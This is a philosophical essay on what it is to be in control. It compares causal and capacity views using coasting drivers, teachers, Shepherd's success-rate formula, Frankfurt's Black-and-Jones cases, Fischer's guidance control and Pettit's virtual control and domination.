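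Buehler would not accept this as a general rule. He describes a man who walks home from the metro with all his attention on a newspaper. As long as nothing gets in his way, the man need not attend to his walking, but he is still acting and still controls his steps. Wu takes attention to be the selection of information for action, so he would say that the man must in some sense be attending to his surroundings, because he is using information about them. Buehler finds this implausible, because the man's motor system uses much information that nobody would normally say he was attending to, such as the position of his limbs and the flow of the scene past his eyes.

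Buehler supports this with a study by Franchak and Adolph, who tracked people's eyes as they hunted for star stickers on an obstacle course. Even when participants had to step over, onto or off an obstacle, they looked directly at it in only 31.8% of cases, and one participant did so in only 8.7%. People can attend to things without looking at them, so Buehler treats the study as additional support for his view, not as proof.

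The causal view also needs to explain when an influence amounts to control. Asma (2023), in *From causation to conscious control*, argues that Shepherd's causal account fails to separate mere causation from control and so leaves the problem of deviant causes unsolved. Her target is Shepherd, but attention raises a similar difficulty for Hendrickx. Buehler mentions a pianist who misses a difficult jump as soon as she attends to the movements of her fingers. Her attention influences the movement but worsens her control of it. So attention does not amount to control just because it has some effect on the movement as it unfolds.

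Asma prefers Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally have practical knowledge, so they know what they are doing and why without observing themselves. The climber knows in general how to let go of a rope, but as his hands loosen he isn't letting go in order to be rid of the weight, and he has to discover that he has let go. Frankie, the hopeless batter, doesn't know what steps lead to a home run, so his success is an accident. On this account, the film-goer's breathing isn't an intentional action either, since she isn't breathing in order to do anything, unlike a speaker who takes a breath before a long sentence. But practical knowledge explains what makes something an action, which leaves the teacher's control of her class unexplained.

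### The driver with hands on, hands off and asleep

Varying what the driver is doing reveals where the views differ. In each case below, the car reaches the bottom of the hill safely, and the table shows whether the driver has control on each view.

| The driver | Able to intervene | Able and ready to intervene | Attending and deciding | Influencing the car's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes small corrections at the wheel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
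| Takes her hands off and watches the road | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes her hands off and thinks about work | Yes | Only if she would notice trouble | No | No |
| Sleeps | Only if she would wake in time | No | No | No |

Hendrickx's view is the one that requires attending and deciding. The last column gives a stricter causal view, on which an effect on the driver herself does not count. So the disagreement about the watchful driver is partly one among causal theorists about what an intervention has to change.

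The distracted driver loses control of the car when her attention goes, which is supposed to show that attention is part of controlling it. Pollard would agree that she loses control, but would say this is because she is less ready to intervene. A driver who is thinking about work may not see a child run into the road. Since the loss of readiness would explain the case just as well, the case doesn't show that watching is an intervention.

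Sleep is a harder case for the capacity view. Suppose a driver falls asleep in a slow car on a wide road, and a ridged strip at the edge would wake her in time to steer back. She is then much like a sleeper whose body wakes her when she has trouble breathing. She would intervene successfully if the car went off course, yet hardly anyone would say that the car is under her control while she sleeps. Pollard's child-minder with the baby alarm has a better claim to be in control, because she is awake and listening. To distinguish the two cases, a capacity theorist has to require both that the person would intervene in time and that she is keeping watch herself, even if she uses an alarm to do it.

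### Whether watching is already controlling

If keeping watch is necessary, perhaps it is already a way of controlling. Buehler's cases show how this can be true of one's own movements. A chef reaches for the lid of a jar that she has seen only from the corner of her eye. When she looks at it properly, more exact information about its position and shape goes straight to her motor system, which adjusts the path of her hand. A walker who sees a cyclist coming glances between the bicycle and the pavement, and what he sees sets the timing and direction of his sidestep. In both cases, attending is part of how the person makes the movement.

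Buehler calls this flexible occurrent control because people can adjust how much control they exercise while they act, often as they choose. The pianist can concentrate on a repeated figure in her left hand or count the beats of an irregular rhythm. Buehler insists that such control is direct. Concentrating on the passage is part of her playing, whereas signalling to a noisy audience to be quiet is not, even though the silence may help her play better.

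Buehler's account is about bodily action, and the mechanism he describes does not extend to a car rolling by itself. The driver's attention gives her information about the car's course, but she is making no movement for that information to guide. Suppose a passenger in the back watches the road just as closely. Both can predict where the car will go, and the car's course would not change if either looked away. Only the driver is in control, because only she can reach the brake and the wheel.

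A causal theorist might answer that the driver, unlike the passenger, keeps deciding not to brake, and that the car keeps its speed because of those decisions. In one sense this is true, since the car would have slowed if she had decided otherwise. But if not braking counts as an influence on the car, then a teacher who hears a fight and stays in his chair is influencing the fight by not stopping it. Counting omissions as influences would make the driver's control occurrent, but it would also make the teacher's neglect a case of occurrent control. And it would make occurrent control depend on what the person could have done, which is what capacity theorists already say about control.

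It seems better to say that the driver is controlling her own attention, which keeps her able to control the car in time. Her watching is an occurrence, and it takes effort on a long hill, but it affects only her unless it leads her to touch the controls.

A person can have a duty to watch something even if watching doesn't change it. Buehler links attention to negligence, which he describes roughly as a failure to take due care that is neither deliberate nor reckless. If the man with the newspaper crosses a crowded boulevard without looking up, he is negligent even if everyone steps out of his way and nobody is hurt. Buehler adds a case he owes to Yannig Luthra, in which a man spends the day on a paper and forgets that his wife has had an important interview. When she comes home and says that everything was fine, he starts telling her about his ideas. He should have remembered the interview,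 and he should have heard the strain in her voice while she was speaking.

Buehler thinks we can blame such people partly because it was up to them where they directed their attention. The same is true of a driver who thinks about work all the way down a hill and happens to meet nobody, since she let her readiness lapse when she could have kept it up. That is enough to blame her, so blaming her does not show that watching the road would have been a way of steering the car.

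The duty does not require unbroken attention. Buehler's chef can talk to a colleague while she makes a sandwich, as long as she attends more closely to her hand as it comes near the blades.

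## Measuring control that is not being exercised

A driver who coasts downhill does nothing to the car, so watching it won't show how much control she has over it. That depends on what would happen if she acted, and Shepherd's causal account measures this as a success rate. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) says that people who intentionally leave something undone may have control over the relevant events without exercising it, because an omission is an absence and absences are not causes. By this reasoning, a driver who decides not to brake has control of the car but is not exercising it.

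### From a lucky hit to a success rate

According to Shepherd, people exercise control by making their behaviour match a plan. A plan contains a goal and the steps towards it, often in a fixed order. Someone shaving, for example, has to apply the foam before using the razor. At first sight, the more closely the behaviour matches the plan that caused it, the more control the person seems to have exercised.

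Frankie, the hopeless batter, is a counterexample because his lucky home run matches his plan perfectly. He has never hit a home run before, and when his coach puts the ball on a tee in practice, he hits the tee more often than the ball. Shepherd grants only that Frankie exercises a little control over the swing.

To find out what Frankie lacks, Shepherd keeps his intention fixed and varies the rest. The ball comes in one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles are slightly more tired. How often would he hit a home run across all these cases? The answer measures the control he possesses. In Shepherd's formula, an agent possesses control to a certain degree, at a given level of match with an intention, if and only if that degree is the agent's success rate at reaching that level. The rate is taken over a sufficiently large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances in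 which the agent has the intention and tries to carry it out. If every case counts equally, it is a simple fraction:

degree of control = cases in which the agent reaches the level or does better ÷ all cases in the set

The book changes the last part of the formula to require that the agent's plan play a causal role in their behaviour in every case in the set, rather than that the agent try. It also widens "intention" to "plan-state", which may include urges and other states that set a goal and move the agent towards it.

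Shepherd illustrates the formula with Bill, who throws darts at a bullseye in 100 different circumstances. His dart hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times, and within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the standard for success, even though nothing about Bill changes. A team-mate would care about the first figure, and a landlord worried about damage to the wall would care about the last. A teacher's control over fights also depends on whether success means stopping a fight eventually or before anyone is hurt.

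Comparing two people by how well each carries out their own plan can be misleading, because a professional darts player's plan for a throw is usually more detailed than an amateur's. Shepherd therefore gives a second version of the formula, which compares how often each player achieves a shared goal, such as hitting the triple twenty.

### Choosing the circumstances

The set of circumstances matters as much as the standard. A set containing only Frankie's home run and one miss would give him a success rate of 0.5, which is absurd. Shepherd says that a set is large enough when adding more cases no longer changes the success rate much. Whoever chooses the set must also say which features stay fixed, which vary, and by how much. They may also weight the cases by how likely they are.

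Weighting can make a large difference. Suppose a driver trying to stop before a line on the road succeeds 98% of the time when the road is dry but only 40% of the time when it is icy. If dry and icy roads count equally, her success rate is 69%. If they are weighted by how often she meets them, and the road is icy one day in twenty, the rate is 95%.

Shepherd also separates the effects of nerves from those of unfamiliar surroundings. *Hot* control is the success rate when the agent has fears or desires that tend to undermine the intention, and *cold* control is the rate without them. Nic makes 91% of his basketball free throws, but when a game depends on one shot, he gets very nervous and misses. He is motivated enough but needs to be able to calm his nerves. *Narrow* control is the success rate when the surroundings stay the same and only the agent's own condition varies, while *wide* control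 is the rate when the surroundings can vary too. An amateur who plays darts well in his own pub but badly in other pubs has less wide control than a professional who plays well anywhere.

People who are standing by often need to act just when they are frightened and the situation is unfamiliar. If a teacher settles a slightly noisy class every day, this mostly shows that she can keep control when she is calm and the problem is familiar. It is weak evidence of what she would do if one child seriously injured another.

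Shepherd denies that any one set gives an agent's true level of control. An agent might score 0.8 across one set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. Combining the sets would produce a single number but obscure why the agent did so badly in the third. Shepherd compares possessing control to a histogram with many dimensions, and accepts that there may be no clear answer to which of two people has more control.

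The choice of set depends partly on what the person choosing it wants to know, so control may seem relative to our interests. Shepherd discusses a similar problem about fragility, raised by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman in 2008. One object is too strong for any human to break, but a giant could break it easily. Another breaks under very light pressure but survives anything a giant does, because giants can't press lightly. Humans would call the second object fragile, and giants the first. Shepherd thinks it reasonable to say that neither is more fragile in an absolute sense.

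Humans and giants could still agree about how each object behaves under any given pressure. Control is relative to interests in the same limited way. Our interests determine which conditions we ask about, but how often the driver would succeed in them depends on the driver, the car and the road. Two people who give the driver's success rate as 0.95 and 0.69 can both be right, provided they say which roads they mean. The higher figure would mislead a passenger about to cross a frozen bridge.

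We have less freedom in choosing the set of circumstances when the question is about a particular occasion. Shepherd imagines Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. If the set fixes only his anxiety, we would predict that he will do badly, and if it fixes only his rest, we would predict that he will do well. To judge what he does now, we have to start from his actual situation and include both. Shepherd applies this rule to exercised control, but it seems right for unexercised control too. Whether a teacher is in control of her class this morning depends on how tired she is and which children are in the room, not on how she would do with an average class.

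In a note to *From causation to conscious control*, Asma reads Shepherd as treating control as something an agent has regardless of circumstances, and objects that even experts can't hit home runs without a good bat and ball. But Shepherd always measures control relative to a set of circumstances, and allows that someone who succeeds only in rare conditions can still possess control in those conditions.

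### Exercising control without accidents

Shepherd uses possessed control to define exercised control. On the final version of the formula, an agent exercises control to a given degree on a particular occasion if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The agent's behaviour matches the plan, or some part of it, to that degree.
2. The behaviour is within a sufficiently normal range for the agent, across a set of circumstances built around the actual one.
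3. The causal route that produced the behaviour is one that leads to that degree of match often enough across the set.
4. The plan is among the causes of the behaviour.

The third condition is meant to rule out deviant causal chains. An earlier draft of the formula required the behaviour to be "non-deviantly caused", which would explain control by something very like control. Success rates avoid this circularity, because we can count an agent's successes, including lucky ones, and then see which causal routes usually produce them. Davidson's climber intends to drop his friend, and the intention makes his hands shake so that he does, but shaking hands don't usually produce the result an agent intends. Similarly, the noise of a gunshot doesn't usually make wild pigs trample the intended victim. So even this causal theory depends on what the agent would do in cases that never arise.

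The formula also prevents luck from counting as extra control. For example, Dwight makes half his free throws. If he produces a successful shot and a miss in the same way, and they differ only because of random noise, Shepherd says that Dwight exercised equal control in both. Exercised control is therefore better expressed as a range than as an exact number.

This helps with actions that usually fail. Shepherd imagines an agent who succeeds only 4% of the time. The real figure for home runs is close to that. Asma cites a report that 3.4% of batted balls became home runs, so even experts rarely hit them. Shepherd replies that if the hits and misses come about in the same normal way, none of them is deviant, although which ones succeed is still a matter of luck. On this view, an expert can exercise a good deal of control in a swing and still need some luck to hit a home run.

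Success that comes too easily is a harder problem. Shepherd describes an angel balanced on the head of a pin who intends to fall. Its intentions produce only random movements, but any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that every such fall is non-deviantly caused, because the angel planned only to make itself fall, and any way of doing so fits that plan.

But suppose that whenever Davidson's climber intends to let go, horror makes his hands shake and he loses the rope. His success is now normal for him and comes about in the normal way, so it seems to meet all four conditions. Yet he still loses the rope rather than letting go of it, as in the original case. Shepherd could reply that the climber planned to open his fingers deliberately, so the shaking does not match his plan. But that reply includes acting deliberately in the content of the plan, when the account was supposed to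 help explain what acting deliberately is. I think the climber's loss of the rope is still an accident even though it happens reliably, which supports Asma's claim that Shepherd has not solved the problem.

Asma's alternative, which relies on practical knowledge, may have the same problem, because Carter and Shepherd point out that Anscombe's followers also have to explain why intentional action is not accidental. Shepherd makes a similar complaint about Wu's theory, which requires an agent's intention to direct an "appropriate" link between attention and movement. This link could also come about by accident, unless "appropriate" already means "not accidental".

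### What dice show about the measure

Asma also discusses Mike, a dice thrower invented by Mele and Moser, and agrees with them that Mike has no control even if he succeeds. The case is also a problem for possessed control. Someone who throws a fair die intending to get a six will succeed one time in six, a rate of about 0.17. By Shepherd's formula, the thrower seems to have more control over getting a six than Bill has over hitting the bullseye.

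The dice thrower would get just as many sixes if he were trying to get a two, whereas Bill would rarely hit the bullseye if he were aiming at the edge of the board. John Bishop's 1989 account of control captures this difference because it requires that the agent's behaviour would have changed to match if their intention had been different. Shepherd considers this too strict, and thinks an agent who can reliably carry out one plan but no variation on it could still exercise control by carrying out that plan.

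A less strict condition than Bishop's would be enough. We could compare how often a result occurs when the agent intends it with how often it occurs when they don't. The two rates are the same for the dice thrower but very different for Bill. Estimating a teacher's control over fights would require the same comparison, because some of the fights that end after she steps in would have ended without her.

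### Effectiveness, fineness and extent

In *Control*, Kearns also measures control by probability. On his definition, a person controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if their pro-attitudes (such as wants and intentions) non-deviantly cause it and make it probable to degree N. For example, a tightrope walker's intention to cross the rope causes the crossing and makes it likely. The definition measures only control that someone is exercising. A teacher whose class is quiet by itself is not causing the quiet, so the definition does not count the teacher as controlling it. Kearns leaves open what non-deviant causation is.

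His distinction between three ways of having more or less control over an object is still useful for describing someone who is standing by. *Effectiveness* is how reliably they produce the result, *fineness* is how precisely they can adjust it, and *extent* is how many states of affairs they control that concern the object. The tightrope walker scores highly on all three for both his body and the rope.

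Suppose a passenger can reach the handbrake of a coasting car but not the wheel. She may be as effective as the driver at stopping the car, but her control is less fine, because she can hardly avoid a jolt, and smaller in extent, because she can't steer. A single success rate for stopping would miss these differences. We can use Shepherd's formula to detect a lack of fineness if we raise the standard for success, such as by requiring a bullseye instead of a dart within five inches. But the formula covers only one plan or goal at a time, so to measure extent we would have to apply it to each thing the person might want the car to do.

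### Adapting to circumstances

A success rate measures how often someone would succeed, but it doesn't explain why. Shepherd explains the rate by the person's causal properties, perhaps their dispositions to behave in certain ways in certain kinds of circumstances. Shepherd admits that, for a single set of circumstances, this amounts to little more than saying that people succeed as often as they do because they are disposed to. The explanation improves when the same dispositions account for someone's results across several sets of circumstances.

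Mayr and Vetter (2023) give a fuller explanation in *Adaptive abilities*, where they ask how abilities, such as speaking or running, differ from other dispositions, such as the disposition to blush. Many philosophers answer that people have the ability to do something if they would do it if they tried. Mayr and Vetter think this captures control over *whether* someone does something but not over *how*. For example, a speaker shortens parts of a 45-minute talk when time is running out, and a cyclist saves her strength on a day's ride. Abilities are adaptive, in that people who exercise them monitor their progress and adjust what they do.

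On this account, having an ability means having a group of powers that work together. An archer must be able to draw the bow, shift her stance, monitor the wind, interrupt a shot, and weigh her wish to hit the target against her other aims. What she notices must also be able to influence how she shoots. Hitting the target is neither necessary nor sufficient for exercising the ability. Anna, a skilled archer, exercises her ability when she does everything right but misses because of a last-second gust. Charlie, a professional, does not exercise his when he is fooling around with random movements and happens to hit the target.

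Mayr and Vetter say that adaptivity need not involve any actual corrections, as long as the person has the relevant capacities and is ready to use them when needed. This comes close to Frankfurt's view of the coasting driver. But they also say that to exercise an ability, a person must use enough of these capacities, not merely have them. Some, such as monitoring, are arguably always in use when behaviour is adaptive. They set no sharp threshold for "enough", so a driver who watches the road as she coasts may be exercising her ability to drive to some extent. She can do this without influencing the car's course, so exercising an ability to control something is not always the same as exercising control over it.

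They regard adaptivity as richer than Shepherd's notion of control because it includes how people fit one aim in with their others. A runner, for example, paces her first lap so that she can finish the race. A compulsive birdwatcher may cleverly adapt *how* he looks for birds but be unable to adapt *whether* he looks, so he keeps looking even in a desert with no birds. A teacher who ended every fight by evacuating the school would have a perfect success rate, but we would hesitate to say that she had her class under control. Shepherd could handle this case by adding the rest of the school day to the plan, but anyone measuring her control would then have to list in advance everything she ought not to disrupt.

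### Whether the agent would try

Both versions of Shepherd's formula for possessed control count only cases in which the agent is already acting on the plan. They don't measure whether the agent would form the plan when needed. The teacher absorbed in his novel may therefore have a success rate close to 1 at stopping fights, because the fights he doesn't hear, and so never tries to stop, aren't counted.

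Shepherd does consider obstacles to forming a plan when defining *voluntary control*. Some people could do a thing if they intended to, but a phobia prevents them from forming the intention. Voluntary control therefore requires a set of circumstances without such obstacles or compulsion. But this excludes those cases from the set instead of counting them as failures, and the success rate still covers only cases in which the agent has acquired the plan. Even if being engrossed in a novel counts as an obstacle, the fights the teacher doesn't hear won't lower the teacher's score.

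We could instead measure how often the teacher succeeds in a broader plan, such as keeping order all morning, on mornings when a fight breaks out. A fight he didn't hear would then count as a failure, provided the plan was influencing his behaviour at the time, if only by keeping him in the room. This would give a fairer figure, but it would combine noticing fights with stopping them, so we couldn't tell from a low score which he was bad at. Mayr and Vetter include monitoring among the powers that make up an ability, but they don't say how to measure it. A head teacher deciding whether to leave him in charge would need to know both how often he would notice a fight and how often he could stop one he had noticed.

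## Standing ready over another agent

Standing ready to correct another agent differs from standing ready to correct a coasting car, because the agent has plans of its own. When a class stays quiet under a teacher's watch, for example, each child may be sitting still for reasons that have nothing to do with the teacher. If an agent does the right thing unprompted, the agent itself is already the source of its conduct, and it is less clear what the watcher's readiness adds.

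### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969) described such a watcher in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, nine years before he wrote about the coasting driver. He wanted to refute the principle, which almost everyone then accepted, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear alone, we can hardly hold him responsible. But he may take the threat seriously and still act only on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then fully responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat if he had decided differently.

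A critic could reply that a threatened man can always refuse and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore adds Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He can tell what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will make him decide and act as Black wants. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, which might be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. In fact, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

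Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism, which Frankfurt's story is often used to support, but argues that the story should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense principle. John Martin Fischer, who has defended Frankfurt's conclusion for decades, admits that every step of the argument is highly contentious. He adds that some journals have stopped publishing articles about such cases.

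Most of that literature is about Jones, but Black is at least as interesting for a theory of control, because he meets every condition that Frankfurt later set for the coasting driver. He is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so effectively. He also watches Jones closely, and he would get his way whatever Jones was inclined to do. If this is enough to put the car's movement under the driver's guidance, it should also put Jones's action under Black's guidance.

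Di Nucci accepts something like this in a footnote to *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*. He says that on the guidance view, Black seems to take part even when Jones acts unprompted, because Black can still correct or stop what Jones is doing. This is hard to believe if guidance is what makes a movement someone's action. If Black had prepared a thousand voters in the same way and they all voted as he hoped, then on this view he would have taken part in casting a thousand votes without intervening in any of them.

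We could avoid this result by requiring that nobody else be guiding the movement, but that would be too strict for control, as it was with the driving instructor. It seems better to say that Black, like Pollard's child-minder, has control over whether Jones performs the action, but the action is not Black's doing. The example of the coasting driver makes the capacity view look more attractive than it is, because nobody else is steering the car, so we don't have to ask whose doing the movement is.

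### Would Jones be acting if Black stepped in?

Di Nucci's main argument is about what would have happened if Black had intervened. Suppose Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Frankfurt's case is supposed to show that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, since he would have done so either for his own reasons or because Black made him. The case therefore requires Jones to be the killer whether or not Black intervenes.

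On Frankfurt's 1978 account, however, a movement is a person's action only if that person guides it. If Black takes over Jones's brain, Jones can't prevent, adjust or stop what his body does. His body kills Smith, but Jones does not, any more than a policeman's baton hits a demonstrator by its own agency. Black would have intervened only because Jones was about to decide not to kill Smith, and even after the intervention Jones does not kill him. Di Nucci concludes that there is good reason to say Jones avoided killing Smith. If so, Frankfurt has not described someone who could not have avoided what he did, and his case conflicts with his own account of action.

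Di Nucci considers a milder intervention. If Jones is about to miss the exit, Black might grab the wheel just long enough to put the car on the right road, and then let Jones drive. Jones would still be acting from then on. Di Nucci replies that Jones would use his regained control to turn back, so Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over.

That reply overlooks the possibility that Black might change Jones's decision in a way that lasts, and that Jones might then carry out the new decision with all his usual skill. Hypnosis and potions could work like this. Someone with an irresistible craving for a drug still guides the needle to the vein and corrects his hand if it slips. He keeps his behaviour on course, which is what Frankfurt meant by guidance in 1978, but he lacks the power to stop. Di Nucci counts that power as part of guidance, but it fits Steward's account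 more naturally than Frankfurt's. The two papers therefore conflict if Black takes over Jones's body, but perhaps not if he only gives Jones an overwhelming desire.

Even if Black does take over, it is unclear how much Jones gains by not being the killer. In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer (1982) had already doubted that Jones would be acting at all if Black's device moved him, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He was responding to Peter van Inwagen, who argued that Jones could have avoided his particular act because an act with different causes would have been a different act. Fischer objected that something different happening is not the same as Jones deliberately doing something different. Jones would have that kind of control only if his own reasoning could lead him to do otherwise, and Black's device would override his reasoning.

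Di Nucci and Fischer can agree that it is not up to Jones whether Smith dies. They can also agree that Jones may have a say, in a thin sense, in whether he is the one who kills Smith, since if he leans the other way, the killing will be Black's. They disagree about whether this alternative matters. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to be the basis of responsibility. But being a murderer is very different from being a murderer's instrument, and a man who learned which he had been would be unlikely to think the difference slight.

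### Controlling a car without having control over it

Fischer later named the two kinds of control that Frankfurt's case separates, and developed them with Mark Ravizza. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains them using two cars. In a car that works normally, a driver intends to turn right, signals and steers to the right, though he could have turned left instead. He has *guidance control* because he actually guides the car, and *regulative control* because he also has the power to guide it differently.

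Suppose that, unknown to the driver, the steering has a fault. It works when he steers right, but if he tried to go any other way, the car would veer right along the same path. He steers right, so the fault never shows. He guides this car just as he guides the working one, and he is not merely causing it to move, as he would if he jerked the wheel while sneezing. But he has no regulative control. Fischer compares him to John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room because he wants to, not knowing that the door is locked.

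Fischer describes the driver with the faulty steering as controlling the car without having control *over* its movements. In *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999), he says the same about people and their own behaviour. The coasting driver, conversely, has control over the car but, on a strict causal view, isn't controlling it.

The driver with the faulty steering also shows a limit of the test that ruled out the dice thrower. That test compares how often a result occurs with and without the intention to produce it. The faulty car goes right whatever its driver intends, so by this test he has no control over the turn either, although he is plainly steering. He differs from the dice thrower because his intention shapes the car's path through a steering system that is working while he uses it. The test measures a person's power over the result and can miss what the person is doing to bring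 it about.

Fischer's guidance control differs from Frankfurt's guidance, which the coasting driver has merely by being ready to intervene. An agent has guidance control over an action when the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism has to be the agent's own so that someone who has been secretly brainwashed doesn't count as having guidance control.

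In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Taylor (2010) explains how Fischer and Ravizza test whether the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons. They keep the kind of mechanism fixed and ask what it would lead the agent to do if there were good reason to act differently. In one example, Jennifer goes to a basketball game. She would have gone even if she had a work deadline, so she doesn't act on every good reason, but she would have stayed at home if a ticket had cost $1,000. For Fischer and Ravizza, one such case is enough to show that her mechanism can *react* to reasons. They are stricter about how it *recognizes* reasons, which it must do in a pattern that other people can understand. A drug user who would refuse a dose priced at $1,000 but take one priced at $2,000 fails this stricter test.

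So guidance control includes a disposition, even though the people who have it are actually doing something. To apply the test to Jones, we hold his ordinary deliberation fixed and set aside Black's device. If Jones had seen a good reason to act differently, that deliberation would have led him to do so unless Black intervened. Black works like a fink, because he would disable Jones's deliberation just as it was about to make Jones act differently. Until then, Jones has a mechanism that responds to reasons.

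Taylor objects that people have no reliable sense of when two actions come from the same kind of mechanism. Fischer and one of his critics, Eleonore Stump, classified mechanisms differently even though both had read the theory closely. The objection is serious for many everyday actions but less serious in Jones's case, since even Taylor thinks that a process involving a microchip differs in kind from ordinary deliberation.

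### The instructor's second set of controls

In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza also use the example of a driving school car with two sets of controls. A learner steers to the right. Her instructor also wants to go right and lets her steer, but if she had tried to go any other way, he would have used his own controls to take the car right. The learner has guidance control but lacks regulative control over the direction, because the car would have gone right in any case. The instructor takes the place of the fault in the steering, but he is a person with a view about where the car should go, so we can ask whether he is in control as well.

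The instructor isn't guiding the car, so he does not have guidance control of it. Fischer introduces regulative control as the power to guide the car differently from how one is actually guiding it, so the instructor doesn't have exactly that either. But he does have the power to guide the car, since he could take it left or right. In the terms used for the teacher and the coasting driver, the learner has occurrent control of the car and the instructor has dispositional control over it.

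Driving schools divide the work in much the same way. Smart Driving's *Did the trainer ensure that the pupil fully understood how the responsibility*, a page on a British site for people who train instructors, suggests telling a beginner that she is expected to control the car and that the instructor can take control in an emergency. A defender of the causal view could argue that if the instructor can *take* control, he doesn't have it yet. But the phrase may mean only that he would take over the driving. Parents who pay for lessons would expect him to have some control over the car even while the beginner is driving.

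The learner and the instructor can both be in control as long as they want the same thing. If they want to go in different directions, only one of them can decide where the car goes, and that is the instructor, whose steering wheel overrides the learner's. But if each has a brake pedal, either can stop the car whatever the other wants, and neither can keep it moving against the other's will. So whether two people can both be in control of something depends on which outcome is in question.

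Unlike Jones, the learner knows somebody is watching. She may brake earlier because she expects the instructor to, or take a risk because she trusts him to save her. His readiness then affects the car by changing how she drives, even if he never uses his pedals. Frankfurt had to keep Black hidden from Jones to isolate what unused power amounts to. People with power over others seldom keep it secret, and much of what they achieve with it depends on others knowing they have it.

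### Power that nobody uses

In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny warned against two ways of explaining powers away. One equates a power with its exercise, as David Hume did when he denied any real difference between them. The other equates a power with its *vehicle*, the feature of a thing that gives it the power. Alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate, but the power is not an ingredient of the whisky.

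Peter Morriss applied the warning to politics in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), where he called these mistakes the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy. Political scientists had often looked for power by studying whose wishes prevailed in actual decisions. That method overlooks people who could have prevailed but had no need to try. Counting money or guns can overstate power, since a rich man may not know how to turn money into votes.

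Someone who says that Black has no power over Jones because Black did nothing commits the exercise fallacy. Someone who says that Black has power just because he owns the device commits the vehicle fallacy, since the device is useless to him if he can't tell what Jones is about to decide. But avoiding both fallacies doesn't settle whether Black controls what Jones does. A causal theorist can accept that an unused power is real and still insist that controlling something means using the power.

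The philosopher Philip Pettit describes more exactly what an unused power contributes. In *The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus* (1995), he asks how self-interest could explain what people do when they mostly act out of habit or friendship, without thinking about their interests. He answers that self-interest may have what he calls virtual control, which means that it isn't producing the behaviour but would intervene if the behaviour went off course. If helping a friend became ruinously expensive, for example, people would notice and start to consider their own interests.

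He compares it to a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, but they explain why its course is *resilient*, because they would have sent the ball back if something had knocked it sideways. They don't explain why it rolls or why it has kept to its line so far. This seems exactly right for Black, who explains why there was never any doubt that Jones would act as he did, but not why Jones acted that way. It is also a good account of what the teacher adds to a class that is quiet anyway, since she makes the quiet more secure but doesn't cause it.

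Pettit's best-known discussion of unused power is his theory of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when someone else has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, meaning without having to take their interests into account. He calls this domination. A slave whose master is kind, lazy or easily charmed may live for years without interference, but Pettit holds that the master still dominates him because the slave can do as he likes only with the master's permission.

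The master need not have virtual control over anything the slave does. Black has a definite aim and will step in if Jones departs from it. A master who doesn't care how his slave spends the day has no such aim, so nothing would prompt him to step in. He is able to interfere but not ready to, which is enough for domination on Pettit's account but not for dispositional control. The difference makes sense because the two ideas serve different purposes. The slave's complaint is that he depends on his master's will, and he still does if the master is indifferent, since the master could start to care at any time. A parent who asks whether a teacher is in control of the class wants to know what the teacher would do as things stand.

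Critics reply that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, domination is everywhere. Any few of your neighbours could overpower you if they joined forces. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who lives near a village and could easily subdue everyone in it, but wants only to be left alone. Kramer thinks the probability of interference matters, so the villagers lose hardly any freedom if the giant is very unlikely to interfere.

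Pettit's book answers the worry about the neighbours by requiring a capacity that is more or less ready for use, not one that somebody has yet to develop. Just as a musically gifted person who has never touched an instrument can't yet play it, neighbours who have never organized can't yet act as a gang. They may be a danger to guard against, but they do not dominate anyone now. For the same reason, the passenger who could take driving lessons was not in control of the car.

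This does not help with the giant, who needs no one's cooperation. Pettit can say that a strong neighbour in a well-run town lacks the relevant capacity, because he can't attack people with impunity. But where no law restrains the giant, Pettit has to accept that the giant dominates the village, however gentle he is. That counts against his view only if domination has to be something the giant does. If it is a relation between him and the villagers, he can be blameless and they can still have good reason to want protection. But Kramer is right that someone deciding where to live would also want to know how likely the giant was to interfere, and they couldn't learn that from his power alone.

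### Whether it happens and whose doing it is

Black and the instructor have power over *whether* something happens, while Jones and the learner shape *how* it happens through their own reasoning and movements. Both seem true of the coasting driver, so we can't use his case to determine which of them control requires.

Two cases show how power over an outcome can vary while authorship stays the same. In Frankfurt's original story, Black ensures that Jones will do what Black wants. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, describes a version in which Black flips a coin just before Jones votes. If it lands heads, Black will let Jones vote for the candidate they both favour, and if it lands tails, he will make Jones vote for the opponent. The coin lands heads, and Jones reaches his decision by the same reasoning as in the original story. Although nothing ensured his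 vote this time, Fischer concludes that it is just as much his own.

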